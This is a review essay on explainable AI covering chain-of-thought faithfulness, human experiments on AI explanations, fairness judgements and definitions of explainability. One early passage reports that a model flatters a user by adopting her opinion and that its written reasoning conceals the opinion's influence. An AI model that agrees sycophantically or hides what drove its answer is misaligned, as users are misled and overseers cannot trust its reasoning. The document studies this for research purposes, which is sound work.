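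Larger models succeeded much more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Some of this improvement may come from better editing, since a model could identify the words that mattered and still fail to replace them convincingly.

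Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to state the main reasons for its answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and closer to the human evidence, but they changed the model's answer less often. The researchers conclude that the instruction made the explanations look more human without making them more faithful to the model.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) found no such advantage for larger models. It tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals when a hint has influenced its answer. In one example, the hint added to a multiple-choice question was "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by one of the options. A second language model read the reasoning and tried to predict the answer the first would have given without the hint. Before any special training, models with four billion and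 235 billion parameters both scored 35% on a measure that combines detecting the hint's influence with avoiding false alarms.

The two findings are compatible, because a model's ability to write an edit that changes its answer is different from its reporting that a hint changed the answer. The claim that larger models are more faithful is therefore too vague to be true or false unless it specifies what their explanations should be faithful to.

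Hase and Potts then trained models to produce reasoning that made their answers predictable. When a model's reasoning misled the predictor, the model rewrote it, often to state the hint's influence, and was trained on the versions that no longer misled the predictor. One large model's score on hints rose by 35 percentage points. On one set of questions, the predictor caught 12% of the answers changed by a hint before this training and 87% afterward, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

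In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no, although it answered yes when the prompt left out the opinion. In its reasoning, it mentioned the user's opinion but not that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it was still sycophantic and answered no, but it wrote that it was adjusting its response to agree with the user. The training does not discourage models from following hints, and it usually changed their accuracy by only one or two points. This is strong evidence that training can improve a model's explanations without improving its other properties.

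However, the improvement was narrow. Models learned to mention the influence of new hints in favour of an answer, but improved little with hints against one. When questions were changed in more general ways, such as by asking about a different substance, predictions improved by about two points. On some datasets, this was because the model's answers had become more predictable, rather than its reasoning more informative.

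Karvonen and colleagues improved models more broadly by training them on thousands of CHIVE's experiments. The models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own answers, even for prompts from a different source. They did about as well as Opus 4.8 did as an outside observer. Another model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

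Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

Most of these studies used language models as predictors because they are cheap and fast. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared language models with human predictors. Hong and Roth started from yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge and altered each in seven ways. For three of these, a language model wrote a related question. The other four were controlled edits inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, roughly that speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. One edit changes the strength of a claim, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Another adds background facts.

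Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The alterations that produced the largest gains differed between the two predictors. When background facts were added, explanations could help the stronger one only a little, because its predictions were already fairly good without explanations. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations seem more or less useful by choosing different test questions.

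The 28 human participants gained much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its larger gains are poor evidence that the explanations would be useful to people.

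## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Someone can learn to predict a model's outputs without getting better at noticing when those outputs are wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known evidence for this, from four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

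Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the amounts the model added, while the rest saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so any differences between the groups came from how the model was presented, not its accuracy.

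The first experiment had 1,250 participants. In four groups, people guessed what the model would predict for a flat, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. As expected, people who saw the simple, visible model were best at predicting its outputs. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Following it would have helped them, since the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

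The researchers used the last two flats to test whether participants would correct a large mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The other flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare participants' estimates with its selling price. Participants who could see the model's workings made larger errors than those whose model had its workings hidden, and participants with no model made the smallest errors.

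A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight amounts were the worst at predicting the model and at pricing ordinary flats. Showing people a model is therefore not enough to make them understand it, even when the model is only a sum of eight terms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. People who had just correctly predicted the model's high price may also have stayed close to it in their own estimates. In the third experiment, about 1,000 people priced every flat before they saw the model, and those with a visible model were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, those with a visible model were again worse at correcting mistakes, except when they had read a warning that the flat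 was unusual.

So the harm depends on the procedure, and a bank could perhaps prevent it with a similar warning. But in none of the four experiments did a visible model make people better at correcting large mistakes. The participants were not property experts, and the results might differ with experts or another kind of model. The same information that hindered participants in pricing flats helped the researchers find the model's weak points. They saw from its figures that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to choose the unusual flats.

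Explanations written by language models have so far done little better at helping people predict a model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, participants became more confident but made only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Depending on how the researchers had altered the question, accuracy fell by as much as two percentage points or rose by as much as six. Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question, but that a persuasive detail could lead people away from a correct guess. One participant read that a model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred how it would answer a question about police officers.

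With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also first answered each question without the explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question twice.

### Deciding better with an AI system

Many researchers have reported that explanations help people make better decisions with AI. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in eight earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow its advice will improve their decisions, whether or not they understand the AI.

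Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each comparison group. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words or phrases in a review that supported the answer or a short written argument for the answer to a logic question. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. Participants earned a small amount for each correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they could not get by always copying the AI.

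On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

This overall result combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. They seem to have made people more inclined to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes about books easy to recognise, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have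 learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried to prevent excessive agreement by having the AI highlight evidence for the opposite answer as well when it was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People who know that the AI might be wrong still need to be able to work out the right answer themselves.

Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations prepared by a person rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that chose explanations by asking its staff whether they helped would have picked these, although they did not significantly improve participants' decisions.

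The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares explanations that show which features mattered with explanations that show similar examples. When people predicted someone's income, their accuracy was 61.1% without AI, 60.6% with AI and feature-based explanations, and 71.1% with AI and examples. When they classified biographies, the figures were 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. Feature-based explanations increased people's reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong. But the analysis was exploratory and the standard errors were roughly three to five percentage points, so the evidence that examples work better is only suggestive, especially for the biographies.

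A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 74 studies of people working with AI, in tasks from classifying images to writing code. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) summarises and reanalyses it. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. People may still have done better with AI than without it, but they usually failed to combine its strengths with their own. Bansal and colleagues' participants did combine them, but did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

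### Judging whether a system is fair

Explanations could help people recognise unfairness, or they could simply make a system seem fairer. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and identified seven claims about explanations and fairness, including these two, which researchers often make. They distinguish formal fairness, which statistics can measure, from perceived fairness, which is a person's attitude to the system or its decisions. If a system is unfair, an explanation that informs people's judgement should usually make it seem *less* fair.

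Deck and colleagues quote mixed results on whether explanations help people judge fairness. In work by Shulner-Tal and colleagues, people tended to consider a system fair when its output was favourable, and almost every style of explanation then worked. Starke and colleagues report that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand that a distribution was biased. This is encouraging, because people's opinions changed in response to a real defect. Deck and colleagues also quote Schoeffer and colleagues' warning that misleading explanations may give people a false impression of fairness, and so lead them to accept wrong recommendations or override correct ones.

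Suppose researchers show people a fair lending model and an unfair one, and ask them to rate the fairness of each from 1 to 5. These invented numbers show how an average rating could mislead:

| | Rating of the fair model | Rating of the unfair model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explanation A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explanation B | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Explanation A raises the average fairness rating, but people still cannot tell the models apart. Explanation B does not change the average, but it helps people recognise the unfair model. An experiment that measures only whether a system seems fairer would wrongly favour Explanation A.

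Other experiments on perceived fairness also have mixed results. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on automated hiring in which telling people what information the AI would analyse had both positive and negative effects on measures such as perceived fairness. It also cites an experiment in which explaining an automated work schedule did not affect how fair healthcare workers thought the schedule was.

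Studies of trust are similarly inconsistent. Kästner and colleagues list studies in which explanations increased trust, had no effect on it, or reduced it. They point out that an explanation can't increase the trust of someone who already trusts a system completely, and may not affect the trust of someone who doesn't understand the explanation. It may also reduce trust by revealing a real problem with the system. Without knowing how good the system was, nobody can tell from a change in trust whether the explanation helped.

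Much of the optimism about fairness that Deck and colleagues found was also too vague to test. Some articles treated explanations as necessary for fairness and others as sufficient, often without saying what kind of fairness they meant. Their search ended in 2022, so their survey has little on explanations from recent language models. The difference between seeming fair and being fair also matters for these explanations, perhaps more so, because language models are good at writing explanations that sound reasonable.

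### Why a single explainability score would mislead

A single score for explainability would work well if explanations that served one purpose usually served the others. A bank could then measure whichever was easiest, such as how well its staff predicted the model's outputs, and assume success at the others.

In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, that assumption would have been wrong. The simple, visible model was the easiest to predict, but people followed it about as closely as the hidden eight-feature model, and in the first experiment they corrected its mistakes less well than those of the hidden models. Averaging the three results would require deciding how much each one matters. An employee who has to overrule bad decisions should care most about correcting mistakes, while someone who has to apply a rule from memory should care most about being able to predict it.

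Results also differed between measures in other experiments. Hong and Roth's participants gained confidence without clearly gaining accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues' participants valued explanations that did not significantly improve their decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found that results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and performance. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) sorted the measures they found in 100 articles about user studies into six categories.

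Explanations that succeed at one purpose often don't succeed at another, which is enough to argue against a single score. The evidence for this is broader than the evidence that explanations do harm. The harm in the pricing experiments came from one type of model and disappeared after a small change in procedure.

Explainability is still a meaningful concept. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a "latent property", which researchers cannot measure directly but can study through its effects on what people do. They therefore want researchers to measure each effect separately. Researchers who report a robustness score also have to specify which changes it covers. They would need to give still more detail with an explainability score. Even if the score were for one purpose, they would have to specify how people use the model, because the pricing experiments gave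 different results for the same model when people saw a warning or made their own estimate first.

### Whether the tasks and methods are to blame

Weak results may mean that the explanations were bad, not that explainability is useless. For the AI-generated explanations of reviews, Bansal and colleagues used LIME, whose simple local models can misdescribe the model they are meant to explain. They also tested explanations in which one of the researchers had chosen the most convincing phrases, and these did not significantly improve accuracy either. This is evidence that making explanations more convincing does not help, but more informative explanations still might, because phrases that argue well for an answer may not reveal when the AI is likely to be wrong.

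Buijsman's suggestion that explanations fail because they don't produce understanding is harder to apply to the pricing experiments. People who could see the simple model understood it better, at least in the sense that they could predict its outputs, but they did not price flats better than people whose model was hidden. Correcting the model also requires knowing about flats and noticing when one is unusual.

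The task may also leave explanations little to contribute. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking this before running an experiment. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information is related to the outcome and always makes the best use of it. Let R(V) be this person's expected score after seeing information V. If X is the features of a case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation calculated from the two, then

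R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation because they could already have worked out everything in it. Real people can't, so an explanation may help them use information they have but overlooked. How much it could help depends on the task. For example, if 60% of loan applicants would repay, approving everyone would be right 60% of the time. If the best possible use of the application forms would be right 65% of the time, explanations can improve on approving everyone by at most five percentage points.

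Guo and colleagues applied this approach to Bansal and colleagues' reviews and to an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. They estimated, in percentage points, how much explanations changed people's accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
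| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Words supporting the AI's answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting the AI's answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Words supporting both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |

For the beer reviews, even an ideal decision-maker who knew what participants had decided would have learned almost nothing more from the explanations. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result. People were much worse at spotting fake hotel reviews than at judging the beer reviews, so explanations could have helped them more.

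This is a good reason not to generalise from beer reviews to every task. But the hotel reviews are not a clear success for explanation either, because random highlighting produced most of the improvement. Random highlights contain no information about why the AI gave its answer. They may have helped by making people give more attention to an AI that was far more accurate than they were, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues found in earlier research.

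Berger and colleagues suggest that the results are also weak because participants rarely have a chance to learn. The typical study in the meta-analysis had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies included a group that learned the correct answer after each case. Without feedback, a loan officer can't discover that a certain kind of explanation tends to accompany bad predictions.

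They compared the results with and without such feedback, using a measure that is zero when people and AI together do as well as the better of the two alone. One unit is roughly one standard deviation. When people had explanations but no feedback, the average was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate relied on only 24 results. For people without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

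If this pattern is real, people may learn to use explanations over time, which a half-hour experiment would largely miss. Banks would have trouble providing the feedback this learning requires, because loans take years to repay. Hospitals might find it easier where a later test confirms or corrects a diagnosis.

The evidence for the pattern is still weak. Studies with feedback may differ from the others in many ways, although the direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other known differences one at a time. Their measure also compares people and AI together with the better of the two alone, not with the same people using the AI without explanations. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and those with explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but so did those who saw only the AI's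 confidence. To test whether feedback makes explanations useful, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback in this way.

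## Explanation as a capacity with a stated target

In the pricing experiments, people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting it, but sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. A company selling such a model could call it explainable because people predicted it well, and a critic could deny this because they missed its errors. Software engineers have a practical reason to avoid such disputes, because they write requirements, which are statements of what a system must do that are precise enough to build from and check against. Several have tried to define explainability in a form that a requirement could use.

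### A definition from software engineering

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, start with explanations. On their account, a representation of some information explains a target X to an audience G if processing it makes any representative member of G understand X. They then define explainable systems:

A system S is explainable by a means M, for a target X and an audience G, if M can produce something that explains X to G.

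M is the means of explanation, which can be a person, another program or the system itself. Bohlender and Köhl call a system self-explainable if it is its own means of explanation.

Their example is a car's navigation system that has to find the fastest way home. It directs the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction, and she wonders why she couldn't stay on. The system had received a message about an accident. An engineer could find that message in the system's log, but the log is too long and technical to explain anything to an ordinary driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough for her.

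The log and the symbol carry the same information, but only the symbol explains the detour to drivers. Bohlender and Köhl use "information" to mean only what is true, whereas a representation can misrepresent. A symbol for an accident that never happened would therefore not be a faithful explanation, even if the driver found it satisfying.

The word "representative" allows for exceptions. The symbol still counts as an explanation for drivers in general even if one inexperienced driver can't read maps. But a spoken message explains nothing to a deaf driver, and whether it counts as an explanation for "drivers" depends on whether the designers assume a representative driver can hear. They could make a system count as explainable by assuming a more capable audience than it will have.

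### Adding context, a goal and proof

A later definition by the software engineering researcher Larissa Chazette and her colleagues includes the context. They call a system explainable if something or someone gives a person information that enables them to understand an aspect of the system in a particular context. Context matters in the navigation example because a driver at full speed can glance at a symbol but can't safely read a paragraph, though the paragraph might serve her better once she has parked.

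*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares this definition with several others and combines them. It distinguishes the system that explains from the system being explained, and allows each to have its own context. In its example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, and perhaps in a different place, an app on his phone explains that the machine was still cleaning itself.

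Leue and colleagues also add a goal, such as helping the user trust the system, and two stricter conditions. The information has to be provably correct and contribute measurably to understanding. "Contribute" is weaker than Bohlender and Köhl's "make", because Leue and colleagues see explaining as a process that may take several exchanges. A small hint could therefore count as an explanation.

Leue and colleagues want explanations that people can deduce from provably correct models of the system and its context. This standard is hard to meet because, as they admit, models of the context always simplify. For example, it may be possible to prove that a navigation system received a message about an accident, but not that the message was true. They also concede that something can be an explanation without being correct or measurably helpful, and say they included these conditions because explanations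 based on false information are undesirable. That is a good reason to require explanations to be correct, but a weaker reason to make correctness part of the definition of "explanation".

The evidence for the refined definition is thin. Leue and colleagues' case study of a traffic management system at a city junction consists of two imagined scenes. In one, the system tells a passenger in a self-driving car about roadworks and a faster route. In the other, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks for the quickest safe way through the junction and receives a route, with live pictures so that he can check it. Leue and colleagues conclude that the scenes confirm their requirements, especially correctness. But they built no system and recruited no participants, so the scenes only illustrate the requirements and do not test them.

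### What a complete claim has to specify

These definitions leave blanks for someone to fill in. A complete claim that a system is explainable has to specify:

- the target,
- the audience,
- the context in which they receive the explanation,
- their purpose,
- the means that produces it,
- a standard of correctness, meaning what has to be true of the system for the explanation to count as faithful, and how exactly,
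- a test of success, meaning what the audience should be able to do afterwards.

Other researchers have proposed shorter lists. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, relate every explanation to an audience, a language and a purpose. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, say that a requirement must specify who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and at what level of detail, and how to verify it.

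Obaidi and colleagues also give an example of an incomplete requirement. They asked 18 software developers to rate requirements, some of which had been written with help from a language model. The one the developers found least helpful for building anything called for explanations "to make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It suggested tooltips and clearer error messages, but did not specify which parts of the app confused people, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check that they worked. A developer could have met it by adding a tooltip to every button. A stricter requirement would be that nine out of ten new users who type an equation the app can't read correct it on their next attempt.

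A precise requirement can still specify the wrong thing. Practitioners surveyed by Obaidi and colleagues ranked correctness among the most important qualities of a requirement, but the researchers left it out of their writing guideline because nobody can judge it from the text alone. Asking people what they want does not fully solve this problem. Obaidi and colleagues cite research on a "why-not mentality", in which people accept offers of explanations because they don't think of the drawbacks. This may be one reason why people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them, as Moshkovitz and colleagues complain.

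### Three explanations at one bank

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the people a prediction affects, such as mortgage applicants, from the experts who use the system and the regulators who oversee it. Their purposes in seeking explanations include contesting a decision and checking that a system complies with the law.

The table fills in the blanks for three people with an interest in the original loan rule, under which the bank approves anyone with a stable income or a guarantor.

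| | Refused applicant | Fairness auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Why the bank refused her | Why the bank refuses reliable applicants from poorer families twice as often | Why so many customers who applied online default |
| Audience | Applicants without technical training | Auditors who can read statistics | Engineers who know the bank's software |
| Context | A letter she reads at home | A yearly audit with access to records | A repair with full access to the system |
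| Purpose | To correct her application or plan the next one | To decide whether the bank should change its rule | To fix the fault |
| Means | A program that tries the rule on altered applications | An analyst who combines the rule with data on families | The written rule and a log of its inputs |
| Standard of correctness | Each change the letter mentions would reverse the refusal | The account reproduces the false-positive rate of each group | Correcting the stated cause removes the wrong approvals and no others |
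| Test of success | She can predict the decision on altered versions of her application | She can predict how a new rule would affect the gap | She can pick out the wrong approvals before rerunning the rule |

The applicant has neither a stable income nor a guarantor. She could add one, the other, or both. If the bank's letter lists only these two gaps as reasons for refusing her, which might satisfy American law, she may conclude that she needs both. She would then wrongly predict a refusal if she added just one, and would be right only about adding both. If the bank tells her that either would have been enough, she can predict all three decisions correctly. This is a small test of counterfactual simulatability, and it distinguishes the two letters even though both are true.

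The auditor is looking at the earlier example, in which the false-positive rate was 20% for wealthy families and 40% for poorer ones. In the report, the analyst traces the gap to the guarantors, since incomes are the same in both groups. To test whether the auditor has understood, the analyst could ask what would happen if the bank stopped accepting guarantors. Both rates would rise to 50%. The gap would disappear, but only because the bank would refuse another 30 reliable applicants from wealthy families and another 10 from poorer ones. The auditor could not work this out from the original rates alone.

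For the developer, suppose the online form records a guarantor for any applicant who leaves that question blank. The rule then approves people who have neither a stable income nor a guarantor, and many of them default. A developer who understands this can list the wrong approvals, namely online applicants with no stable income who skipped the question. Asking for this list tests her understanding better than asking her to repair the form because, as Bohlender and Köhl point out, an engineer given a ready-made fix may be able to repair a fault without understanding it.

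Only the auditor's column depends on fairness. Someone who thought equal error rates had nothing to do with fairness would want to rewrite the auditor's target and standard of correctness, but could leave the other columns alone. The developer needs a notion of accuracy because she is investigating a pattern of wrong approvals. The applicant needs neither concept, since her letter would be just as good an explanation if the rule were inaccurate and unfair, and might then be more useful to her. The letter does show how close she is to approval, which is a robustness measure, but the bank can write and test the letter without the concept of robustness.

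This better answers whether explainability can be defined without mentioning the other properties on the list. The general definition mentions none of them, although someone may mention one when specifying the target. Similarly, readability isn't part of chemistry just because an article about chemistry can be readable.

### Whether the result is still a property

Having so many blanks doesn't by itself stop explainability from being a property of a system, since many ordinary properties have blanks too. A Finnish newspaper is readable to people who know Finnish and to few others, but we still count readability as a property of newspapers. Salt is soluble in water but hardly at all in oil, and how much dissolves also depends on the temperature. At room temperature, about 36 grams dissolve in 100 grams of water.

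Explainability is a capacity, like solubility, which salt has even if it never dissolves. Merry and colleagues similarly distinguish an explainable model from an explained one, for which someone has produced a verified explanation. If a bank could explain its lending model's decisions to customers but never does, the model is explainable but the customers remain uninformed. Merry and colleagues add that a model can be explainable but wrong. For example, a rule that gave loans to people with large feet would be easy to explain, even though foot size has no bearing on whether they will repay.

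People often call a substance "soluble" without naming a solvent, and others assume they mean water. Bohlender and Köhl hope that "explainable" will eventually work the same way, once each field has settled what has to be explainable to whom. Until then, requiring a system to be "explainable" without specifying both is too vague to be useful.

The comparison is less exact for the means of explanation. For about three thousand years nobody could read clay tablets written in Linear B, an ancient Greek script. They became readable in 1952, when Michael Ventris deciphered the script, though the tablets had not changed. A neural network can likewise become explainable when somebody invents a better method. So a certificate that a network is or is not explainable should list the methods the inspectors tried.

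*Explainability Is Not a Feature*, a 2026 position paper, reviews the literature and concludes that explainability is a relational and context-dependent requirement rather than an intrinsic technical property of models. The requirement varies with people's roles, the decision and the risks. The paper also warns that indiscriminate explanations can undermine trust. Its position is largely compatible with Bohlender and Köhl's definition, which makes explainability relative to a target and an audience, much as a text's readability depends on its reader. Explainability can also be a requirement and still be a property, just as the ability to carry 40 tonnes is a property of a bridge even when an engineer requires it.

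Explainability often depends on more than the AI system. If a bank's analysts produce the explanations, the bank as a whole has the capacity to explain, and the ISO/IEC phrase "property of an AI system" is accurate only if the system includes the analysts.

### Whether explanations are found or made

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, go further in rejecting the idea that explanations already exist inside a model and only need to be uncovered. They draw on the theorist Karen Barad, who argues that observers, their instruments and the things they observe take shape together and have no fixed boundaries beforehand. On this view, an explanation emerges from the neural network, the people studying it, their tools and the setting, and different combinations can produce different explanations.

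Morreale and colleagues argue, for example, that researchers imposed a human category on a language model when they grouped several of its internal features under the label "Michael Jordan". Their evidence is that some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners.

Morreale and colleagues would like software to display several explanations at once, including contradictory ones. In an interface they imagine for a music-generating program, one tool labels a string passage as the melody, another labels it as accompaniment, and a musician explores the disagreement. They describe their framework as primarily conceptual and have not tested such an interface with users.

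They are right that what counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking and which tools they have. But some facts about a model don't depend on this. The loan rule would approve our refused applicant if she had a guarantor, whether or not anyone asks. Bohlender and Köhl's distinction can accommodate both points, since the information is the same for everyone but the audience determines whether a representation of it explains anything. Even the "Michael Jordan" example seems to need such facts. The label is bad because of what the features respond to, which the researchers could discover or get wrong.

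### Moving the vagueness into "understanding"

Defining explanation in terms of understanding may only replace one vague word with another. Bohlender and Köhl raise this objection themselves and partly accept it. They reply that understanding is more tangible, that psychologists already study it, and that the definition makes clear whose understanding matters. Engineers can judge what makes them understand, but designers whose audience is the general public need research on that public.

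This is too optimistic about people's ability to judge their own understanding. A stronger reply is that understanding shows in what people can do. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that the field should aim at understanding, with different methods for people with different knowledge and interests. Páez develops the idea in *Axe the X in XAI* by treating understanding as success in using what one knows. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming knows the cause but may not understand it. If she understands it, she can connect the cause to the effect and work out what would happen if things were different. Someone who understands an AI system might show it by repairing the system, predicting its behaviour or even gaming it.

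Researchers can observe such abilities without agreeing on a general theory of understanding, but they have to choose which ability they want. Leue and colleagues count a person as understanding something if she has "one or several understanding-related abilities". This condition is too easy to meet, because recognising the word "guarantor" in a letter might be enough.

Whether an explanation succeeds can depend on which ability is tested. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that Páez describes, people who received only counterfactual explanations of a system's advice were no better than people who received none at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the advice in new situations. Explanations in the form of rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. Páez concludes that a counterfactual tells people how to change an output but not why it changes.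 This fits the loan example, where an applicant told only that a guarantor would have been enough still can't tell whether a job would have been. A letter stating that either would have been enough would give her the whole rule.

So "understanding" stays vague in general, but a claim that specifies a test does not, although someone may still choose a poor test.

Páez would go further and replace the word "explanation" with "understandable AI". Even with the new name, Alice would still have to say what she wanted to understand, as her seven questions about her spam filter show.

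### How true an explanation has to be

Páez also disagrees with Leue and colleagues about whether explanations must be true. *The Pragmatic Turn* argues that the traditional demand for strictly true explanations is impossible to satisfy for many opaque models, and that people can gain understanding from simplifications that are "true enough" for their purposes. A map of an underground railway distorts the distances between stations, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way. Similarly, a small decision tree can help people understand a large neural network that it only approximates. Leue and colleagues would count the tree as an explanation only if its information were provably correct.

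The disagreement becomes smaller once the claim has a target. The railway map is wrong about distances but has to be right about which stations are on which line, because passengers use it to decide where to change trains. Suppose a decision tree agrees with the bank's neural network on 95% of applications. It could give a developer a useful overview if she knew how often it differed from the network. But if the bank used the tree to write refusal letters, some applicants would receive reasons for a decision the network had not made, so the letters would need a higher standard than the overview.

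### Manuals and experts

Bohlender and Köhl allow people to be the means of explanation and accept manuals as a typical way of explaining what a system can and cannot do. This may seem to make almost anything explainable, since someone could write a manual for it.

A manual can help with only some targets. A driver can look up whether she can make the navigation system stay on the motorway, because the designers knew that when they wrote the manual, but she can't look up why the system left the motorway today.

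Human experts are harder to exclude. Given enough time, an engineer with the system's logs could probably explain any detour, and the bank's analysts any refusal, but context limits what they can do. If each explanation takes an analyst an hour and the bank refuses 1,000 people a day, it would need 125 analysts working eight-hour days. With two analysts, it could explain at most 16 refusals a day, so it could truthfully claim that its model is explainable to the few applicants who appeal, but not to everyone it refuses.

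Experts also make it harder to tell how much of an explanation's success is due to the model. A bank choosing between two models should therefore compare them with the same target, audience, context and means. If the same two analysts, given the same amount of time, write letters that applicants understand for one model but not the other, the difference probably lies in the models. Someone could likewise compare the readability of two textbooks by giving them to similar groups of students, even though readability depends on the reader.

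Bohlender and Köhl's basic definition also requires only that the means be able to produce an explanation, not that it produce one when somebody asks. They leave that complication for later work. A law meant to ensure that applicants receive explanations therefore has to require the explanation as well as the capacity.

### Persuasion that passes for understanding

A persuasive letter may make an applicant think she understands a decision when she doesn't. Bohlender and Köhl exclude this case because their definition requires her to actually understand the decision, but they admit that the difference is hard to spell out. Asking her whether the letter was clear would not show whether she understood it. In some of the experiments with people, explanations raised confidence without clearly improving performance.

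A test of prediction catches many persuasive but false explanations, but not all. Suppose everyone the bank refused last year was a tenant, and everyone it approved owned a home. A letter saying "We do not lend to tenants" would let readers predict all of last year's decisions, even though housing is not part of the bank's actual rule. The mistake would show up only when someone tried an unusual case, such as a tenant with a stable income, whom the bank would approve. Any finite set of test cases might miss such a mistake in an explanation of a large model, so someone also has to check the explanation against the model itself.

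Correctness is not enough either. A full printout of a neural network's parameters is accurate, but an applicant who received it would not learn from it why she was refused. A complete claim of explainability therefore needs both a standard of correctness and a test of success.

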